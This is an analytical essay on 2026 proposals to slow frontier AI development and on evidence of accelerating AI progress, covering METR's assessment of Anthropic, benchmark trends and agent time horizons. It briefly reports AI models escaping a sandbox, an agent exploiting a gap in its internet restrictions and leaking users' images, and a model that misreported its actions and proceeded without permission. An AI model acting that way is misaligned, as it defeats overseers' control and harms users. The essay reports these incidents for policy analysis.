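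MIRI and Amodei disagree about how much careful development can reduce the risk, as well as about speed. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, in which case a slower pace gives them the time they need. But if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, a slower pace only postpones the disaster, unless someone finds out how in the meantime.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather speed up defences than slow AI. Since 2023 he has argued for d/acc, or defensive accelerationism, which favours technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software proven free of certain faults. In the example above, this means shortening the 12 months instead of lowering the pace, and an accelerationist could support it. Defences may still come too late, so in 2025 Buterin also proposed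 that large AI hardware should need weekly approval from international bodies to keep running. In an emergency, the world could then cut its available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

### What companies slowed in 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its AI training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment used to test it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models meant for release and used the time to strengthen security and monitoring. Its largest planned run also stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*.

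In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after more incidents. In one, an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, and users' images leaked, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* notes that the company hopes to train the same base model further for later versions. The cancellation therefore stopped one release but not the research behind it. By 22 November, OpenAI was publishing measurements of GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model, which suggests that development had continued, although OpenAI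 may have trained the base model for either one before the pause.

Anthropic's delay came later, and Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company moved pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and safety work is not ready. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models and adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new model may help build the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone.

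If a new generation of models takes 120 days, a 14-day waiting period lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by at most 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model.

Meanwhile, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and KSL reported that Amodei issued his September call while METR was still gathering the data. Even if Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks of a year, the other 46 weeks at double pace would bring 1.77 times the old yearly progress. To return to the old pace through pauses alone, the company would have to pause for six months each year. Anthropic's voluntary steps have so far been small compared with the acceleration Amodei warns about. This does not make his argument wrong, and a company can consistently support a rule for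 everyone while it races in the rule's absence.

### Slowing alone

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to companies that don't, leaving less careful companies in the lead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* drew that contrast between OpenAI and Meta in August. Axios calls the problem a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it is one depends on how bad the companies think a catastrophe would be.

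Suppose two companies each add 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe if they race. A company that races while its rival slows gains 1 unit, and one that slows while its rival races loses 2. If both do the same, neither gains or loses any units from competition. In a catastrophe, each loses *C* units. If the rival slows, the expected payoff is 1 − 0.1*C* for racing and 0 for slowing, so slowing is better if *C* is above 10. If the rival races, the expected payoffs are −0.2*C* and −2 − 0.1*C*, so slowing is better only if *C* is above 20.

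| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Best choice if the rival slows | Best choice if the rival races | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Race | Race | Both race, and both end up worse off than if they had slowed |
| 15 | Slow | Race | Each does what it expects of the other |
| 25 | Slow | Slow | Each slows, even alone |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma, where an agreement to slow down fails without penalties. In the second row, each company needs only good evidence that the other has slowed, which embedded evaluators could supply. Anthropic has committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The two companies also plan to set up a joint standards body with Google by early 2027.

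The evaluators' position is still weak. thezvi writes that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic has promised this access to six METR staff. It also reported that someone who co-wrote METR's study of Anthropic received and declined a job offer from the company during the project. METR says it would now require a person in that situation to step aside.

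A law would bind even companies that make no voluntary commitments, but President Trump opposes one. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto. He thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, might attract enough Republicans.

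### Checking another country

Amodei cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI. The New Indian Express objects that SALT capped missiles, which satellites could count, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test-ban treaty did not ban underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

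Supporters of a slowdown answer that inspectors could check the equipment instead of the rate of progress. The AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor traffic inside data centres, and modified hardware that can run models but not train them. These methods need development before a treaty can depend on them. If governments had to act sooner, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips. An undeclared data centre would remain a danger in either case. The group thinks embedded auditors would be enough within the United States.

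A slowdown by the United States alone would have to be short. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn much from American models. Beijing has been unenthusiastic about Amodei's proposal, which would also tighten controls on chip exports. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. A joint agreement could last for years, but the United States can hardly present it as a shared safety measure while describing it at home as a way to stay ahead.

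### Deciding when to resume

In June 2026 OpenAI said democratic governments must ultimately set the rules for AI, and a day later Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Neither position specifies the conditions under which development could continue, and the later proposals differ on those conditions.

| Proposal | What must happen before development goes further | Who judges |
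|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days pass | Nobody needs to |
| Pachocki's thresholds | Monitoring reaches a milestone | Not settled |
| AI Futures Project's risk cap | Estimated risk falls below a limit | A panel of outside assessors |
| October 2025 statement | Scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe, and the public supports it | No named body |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Comprehensive federal rules take effect, though superintelligence stays banned | Congress |

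A waiting period is easy to enforce, but it ends whether or not anyone has solved a problem. A threshold avoids this if it measures the right thing. Pachocki proposes perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. One possible milestone he suggests is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he does not say how to measure success or who would verify it.

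Perplexity would also have missed much of recent progress. Thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity in OpenAI's own data, although almost three years separate them. Most of the gains in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each splits text into pieces differently. Pachocki proposes using perplexity with other measurements, and assessments of progress would have to rely heavily on those.

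A cap on risk directly limits what a slowdown is meant to reduce. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a cap of 1% per company, per month, on the chance of AI irreversibly taking power from people. If three companies operated at that limit for 18 months, the total risk would be 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The group accepts a figure this high only because it estimates the risk at full speed to be 75%. Over three years at the same monthly limit, the total would rise to 66%, so slowing down helps only if it also lowers the monthly risk.

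The estimates may be unreliable. Two of the group's own researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that nobody can yet judge a model's future dangers well enough to regulate case by case, and that Amodei's plan could legitimize dangerous development. This is the best reason to pause that does not depend on anyone's risk estimate, though someone would still have to decide when to end the pause.

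### Whose interests a slowdown serves

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes much the same accusation of regulatory capture as Sacks, and adds that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. An agreement among the leading companies to limit progress would also resemble a cartel, so they would need an exemption from competition law.

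Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objects that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei has since written that states should be free to go further than federal law, and that obeying a safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits. He has promised to make such legislation a priority. Bullock suggests testing that promise by drafting the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

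Limits on only the largest training runs would spare smaller companies. The case for slowing also has many supporters with no commercial interest in it. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly. The number of supporters makes it hard to explain the whole movement as a commercial strategy, though it doesn't prove them right.

### Where the case could fail

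The calendar-time argument fails if AI speeds up every stage of building safeguards as much as it speeds up building better models. It is less urgent if progress has not sped up much, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of its own models' progress. But even the old pace may be too fast for legislatures, so a slowdown could still be worthwhile.

The case for pacing also assumes that safety research can succeed and that companies will spend the extra months on it. The case for a ban assumes, more pessimistically, that superintelligence would remain uncontrollable for as long as the ban lasts. Both policies require either that every developer close to the frontier takes part or that the delay is shorter than the participants' lead over developers who don't.

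The risk must also be large enough, and fall fast enough, to justify losing the benefits of AI in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, the best delay ranges from none to several decades, depending on the size of the risk, how fast it falls, and how much people discount the future.

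## Whether capability scores are rising faster than before

Amodei dates the latest speed-up to roughly the summer of 2026. Among publicly available models, the clearest speed-up came two years earlier, and scores have risen fairly steadily since. The main evidence for a more recent speed-up comes from inside a single company.

### Released models on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, implying an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The scores are too noisy to distinguish between rates of 14, 15 and 16 points a year.

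Comparing only pairs of models can easily make measurement error look like acceleration. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 7.7 points higher eight months later, a pace of about 11.5 points a year. The pace after that was 16 points a year, which looks like an acceleration of nearly 40%. But if each score has an error of 2 points, a pace measured over eight months has an error of more than 4 points a year, about as large as the apparent change.

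Evidence for the 2024 speed-up comes from more than one index. Epoch AI tested four measures, including its own index and METR's time horizon, and found a clear acceleration in several. The speed-up seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI previewed the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, some months after the bend in the index, but the scores are too noisy to date the bend precisely. Epoch AI warns that few benchmarks span enough generations of models for this kind of test, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

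### How the start date changes METR's doubling time

METR's time horizons go back further, to a model that could manage only tasks that take a person two seconds.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
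| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In January 2026 METR revised its test suite, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. With the new suite, it estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These imply growth by factors of 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at a factor of about 10 a year, compared with about 3 before 2024.

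Most of the difference comes from the year between March 2023 and March 2024, when the longest horizon stayed close to 4 minutes. A fit that starts in 2024 leaves that year out and includes only the rise that followed. Counting the doublings between a starting model and Claude Opus 4.5 gives a similar pattern, as the next table shows for three starting models.

| Starting model | Doublings | Days | Days per doubling | METR's fit from about that date |
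|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.2 | 2,475 | 187 | 196 |
| GPT-4 | 6.5 | 986 | 151 | 131 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.3 | 630 | 100 | 89 |

Opus 4.5 is almost the same number of doublings above GPT-4 as above Claude 3 Opus, but the doublings from GPT-4 took a year longer. The 89-day figure depends on treating 2023 as the end of a slower era rather than a pause in a steady trend, which is a matter of judgement. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut removes only a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the 100-day doubling time in the last row to about 105 days.

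Later estimates fall between the extremes. The AI Futures Project and Anthropic both estimate a doubling time of around four months. Epoch AI's index gives the same figure, because 15 points a year at 5 points per doubling is three doublings a year. Before April 2024, the index rose 8 points a year, which converts to a doubling every seven or eight months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. Both measures therefore show a speed-up of roughly the same size around 2024.

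*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster pace will be temporary. Spending on reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models, began as a small part of companies' compute budgets, so they could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a sizeable share, which the analysis projects for 2026 or 2027, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

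To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the model usually completes and longer tasks that it usually fails. The longest task in METR's suite takes a person about 30 hours, according to Todd, and METR treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Todd converted Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's index into a time horizon of about 40 hours, which is longer than any task in the suite.

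Few tasks lie near that end of the scale. Suppose a suite had five tasks longer than 16 hours and a model completed four of them. The 95% interval for its true success rate on such tasks would be 28% to 99%, so the model might be well short of a 16-hour horizon or far past it. Repeating the same five tasks would help only a little, because they may not be typical of long tasks.

METR's very wide interval for Opus 4.5 already showed the problem in late 2025. A METR researcher wrote that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR thought the top of the interval was probably noise from too little test data. The article also reported that the model's 50% horizon was the longest METR had measured, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older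 models.

The 80% horizon is useful because it stays within the range of the tasks for longer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. The institute also tracks hacking, and in late 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May, it found that the newest models were ahead of trend. Progress in hacking may therefore have sped up in 2026 while Epoch AI's broad index stayed on trend, which is possible because an average over dozens of benchmarks can hide a jump in one field.

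### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public scores leave out models that companies have not released. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to thezvi, Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of how efficient its methods had become, headcounts and staff surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees on a range of subjects, excluding the most sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team did not get unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

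The main published result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

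Three of the models behind this result finished training between July and October 2026 and had not been released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR knows them only as Models 2, 3 and 4. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes that model's tests, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

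| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's main fit to the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models added | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval accounts for chance variation in the scores but not for the choice of analysis method. The alternatives Lorica summarises in the third and fourth rows show that this choice matters at least as much. A value of 1.1 means there is barely any acceleration. METR's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the project's staff share this judgement, though there was some disagreement within the team.

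METR had not expected this result. It reasoned that each further improvement takes more effort than the last and that progress depends heavily on growing compute, so a large speed-up would need an unusual increase in something else. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration, about 80%, to AI's help with research, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

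### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the redacted material. It acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

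Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a separate report from Anthropic.

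Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That is possible, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence deserves some weight because METR saw it and came to believe in a speed-up it had thought unlikely, but outsiders can't tell how much weight to give it. NDTV notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

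METR says its estimate could be too high because the AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

### How a steady frontier and a doubled pace can both be true

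The public frontier is the best score among all companies' released models. A company can speed up a lot without changing the frontier if it starts from behind or holds back its newest models. The table gives invented scores for an industry where both happen.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Gain in first year | Gain in second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's best released model | 140 | 155 | 170 | 15 | 15 |
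| Company's best model, released or not | 131 | 146 | 174 | 15 | 28 |
| Company's best released model | 131 | 146 | 169 | 15 | 23 |
| Public frontier | 140 | 155 | 170 | 15 | 15 |

Inside the company, the pace has almost doubled. An outsider who follows its released models sees the pace rise by about half, because the company starts delaying each release by two months in the second year. An outsider who follows the frontier sees no change.

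Todd raised the catch-up objection in the spring of 2026, after Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index, so its models might just have been closing the gap. Catching up is easier than leading, since a company can learn from what its rivals have already shown to work. Catch-up would explain the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models. The same drop would also appear if those companies had sped up too, but only in models that METR could not see.

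Catching up probably doesn't explain all of Anthropic's gains. For it to explain a 28-point rise in a year when the frontier rose by 15, Anthropic would have had to start about 13 points behind, nearly a year of industry progress. But in November 2025 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon METR had ever measured, so the company was not a year behind any competitor on programming and similar tasks, which probably weigh heavily in the AECI.

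The slow-baseline objection is that an unusually slow earlier pace may inflate the ratio of current to past progress. If Anthropic's normal pace before October 2025 was 18 points a year but bad luck or poor decisions held it to 15, then a current pace of 28 is 1.9 times the recorded baseline but only 1.6 times the normal one. Working out how much to correct for this requires knowing Anthropic's history, most of which isn't public.

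Todd suggests in a footnote that Anthropic tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. Such a mistake would not change the ratio between the old and new slopes, because shifting or stretching the whole scale affects both equally.

### What it takes to find a bend

The simplest test fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, and asks whether the second is steeper by more than chance would explain. If each score has an error σ, the error in a fitted slope is

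σ/√(Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²)

where *t* is each model's date and *t̄* is the average date. The sum grows quickly as the dates spread out, so a longer record helps much more than extra models from the same month. The table assumes one model every two months and an error of 2 points per score.

| Time since the suspected bend | Models | Error in the new slope, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 17 |
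| 6 months | 4 | 5.4 |
| 1 year | 7 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 13 | 0.9 |

If scores go from rising 15 points a year to rising 28, the change is impossible to confirm after two months, barely visible after six and clear after a year. A change from 15 to 18 would still be doubtful after a year. METR's interval is wider than this example would give, partly because the earlier rate is uncertain too, and perhaps because the real scores are noisier.

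The choice of date for the bend adds a further error that the formula leaves out. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic fitted a trend to its index several times, placing the bend at a different model each time. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second figure depends almost entirely on the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview two months afterwards. The next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend line.

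An analyst who looks at the scores first will naturally put the bend just before a jump. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the analyst chose the date in advance. Someone who tries ten dates and reports the best would get a false alarm about 40% of the time if the ten tests were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The tests overlap, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%. Analysts can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence, or by fixing the date and testing it on models released later.

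METR's result partly meets the second standard. Anthropic had already published a fit with a bend at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, before most of the models in METR's data existed. METR's bend falls within weeks of Anthropic's, and the two ratios are nearly the same.

But a single jump can also look like a steeper slope. Suppose scores rise at 15 points a year, except for one sudden gain of 5 points halfway through the second year. A straight line fitted to that year has a slope of about 22.5, which is 1.5 times the old pace, although progress was no faster before or after the jump. Mythos Preview was a jump of about this size. It scored roughly 8 points above Opus 4.6, when two months at the old pace would have added fewer than 3, and it arrived about halfway through METR's year. Todd thought an unusually large training run might explain the jump, since the model cost about five times as much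 to use as its predecessors. A jump like that brings future progress forward but doesn't make later progress faster.

The models that came after Mythos Preview are therefore the most informative. Their scores should stay a fixed distance above the old trend line if there was a single jump, and keep moving further above it if the pace has risen. The released models are consistent with either explanation. Models 2, 3 and 4 raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which favours a faster pace, but this evidence comes from three models over about four months.

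### The sceptics and the replies

Naam (2026) made the best-developed sceptical case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published five weeks before METR's assessment. He saw no signs of runaway acceleration and argued that keeping up even the present pace takes exponentially more resources. His larger claim, that AI's contribution to its own improvement is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, concerns the cause of progress more than its measured pace. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he might be doing the same, and that the question needs better data.

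In the spring, Naam had converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale, where it landed close to the industry's trend. Anthropic's own chart showed the same model as six months of progress in two months. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that both charts use the same numbers from Anthropic. The charts don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's compares the model with the company's own past and Naam's compares it with the whole industry. Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's past but roughly where the industry was due to be, which fits the catch-up explanation.

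Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change, but he thinks the internal models rule out that reading. He quotes Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration is visible only if unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised, and notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

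Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She believes Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, and considers this acceleration the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, and finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra predicts much faster progress to come, but this depends on the gains compounding, which a year of scores cannot establish.

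Naam's evidence and METR's mostly concern different things. Naam's is strongest on released models across the industry, where the pace since 2024 looks steady. METR's is strongest on one company's internal models, where the pace is more likely to have doubled than to have stayed the same, though a good part of the increase could come from one jump and a slow start. No comparable outside assessment of another company exists. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI itself found only a small increase, which suggests that the doubling is not yet industry-wide.

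Catching up can explain Anthropic's faster gains only until it draws level with the industry. If it keeps gaining 28 points a year after that, while the old industry trend is 15, its best model will be 13 points above the trend a year later. At 5 points per doubling, its time horizon would be about six times as long as the trend implies. The public frontier would also start to rise faster if Anthropic released the models.

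## Whether higher scores mean faster real work

Benchmark scores matter mainly as a guide to what AI can do outside the benchmark. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam used figures from inside two frontier companies to argue that the scores are a poor guide. He found that AI handles tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons gives roughly 6 and 9 hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of fast take-off from the AI Futures Project, overshot by a factor of more than 100.

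A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months and the gap stays constant, real work trails the benchmarks by about 20 months. That lag would delay the forecasts but not refute them. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

### How OpenAI counts a success

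Google's chart, published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, covers only one period, so it shows no rate of growth. OpenAI has released monthly data twice. The first release, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to sort the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents by the estimated time a person would need. The classifier also judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome it could not establish. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates, unlike most of METR's, and the sample contains only work that researchers chose to give to agents.

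In that first release, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, gives two success rates for agents working on their own. Fitting the curve METR uses to estimate time horizons to those two rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths, gives a rough check on Naam's claim.

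| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon grew at a rate that would double it in about a year and a half. The slow growth Naam reports at 80% can therefore be real even if agents are improving quickly on long tasks. The success curve was flatter in October than in March, so task length explained less of the agents' failures.

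These estimates are sensitive to small changes in the data, because each curve is fitted to two points and the 80% horizon lies far outside the range they cover. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 36 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.

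That adjustment can matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. Suppose the October curve covers only requests that an agent could in principle complete, and one in ten of all requests is impossible. The agent then has to succeed on 89% of the possible requests to reach 80% overall, and the measured horizon falls from 16 minutes to 6. Naam reports that the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change any of his main conclusions much.

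An agent's success depends at least as much on the kind of task as on its length, and a single time horizon averages over these differences. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run and serve models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

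### Whose hours count

METR's human times reflect the speed of a newcomer to a project, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates reflect their own specialists' speed, a tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to about 3-fold and 4-fold. METR found that maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. A 5-fold difference would reduce the gaps to about 7-fold and 8-fold, and an 18-fold difference would reduce both to about 2-fold.

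This could explain most of the gap in level. The gap also depends on whose speed OpenAI's classifier uses to estimate "the time a human would take", and a biased estimate would shift every horizon by the same factor. But a constant difference between ways of measuring time cannot make the gap widen.

The expert's time is the better measure for an employer choosing between an agent and its own expert for a job, but the newcomer's time is closer to what an agent saves someone who has no expert to call on.

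### Passing a test and finishing a job

Programmers usually submit their work to a project as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Most coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of this review. In a short research update published in its *Notes* in March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Human feedback could make some of the rejected changes acceptable, but giving it takes up time that the agent was supposed to save.

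Such rejections lower the 80% horizon most. If half of an agent's passing work were unusable at every task length, its success rate could never exceed 50%, so it would have no 80% horizon.

Workplace tasks are also messier than benchmark tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses METR's own list of differences to argue that its chart gives almost no information about whether AI will replace workers. METR's tasks involve no other agents, few scarce resources and few mistakes with heavy penalties. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) adds that goals at work often change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone has done a job well. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Witkin's conclusion is still too strong, because a test that is a poor guide to how long a job an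 agent can take over can still be good at showing which of two models is better.

One newer benchmark, ShellBench, draws on more than 10 million real interactions with agents, and its tasks include out-of-date information and attempted fraud. The best agents failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. GPT-6 Astra had the top score, but when each task was run three times under identical conditions, it completed fewer than half of the tasks every time. An average success rate doesn't show this consistency, which matters to people who rely on an agent.

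### When better agents get harder work

People change what they delegate as agents improve. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes users moving from short exchanges to longer, harder tasks as Codex, its coding agent, got better at working alone. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this shift, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. In the invented example below, every task takes a person three hours.

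| | Share of tasks in March | Success in March | Share of tasks in October | Success in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 50% | 45% | 65% |
| Open-ended | 20% | 10% | 55% | 25% |
| All tasks | 100% | 42% | 100% | 43% |

The agent improves by 15 percentage points on both kinds of work, but its overall success rate barely changes because more of the work is now the harder kind. A similar shift could partly explain Naam's slow growth at 80%.

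The bias can also run the other way, because researchers learn which jobs agents do well and may stop delegating the rest. That would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March. Its published rates can't separate this effect from better models, but testing old and new agents on the same sample of real requests would.

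### Work that calls for judgement

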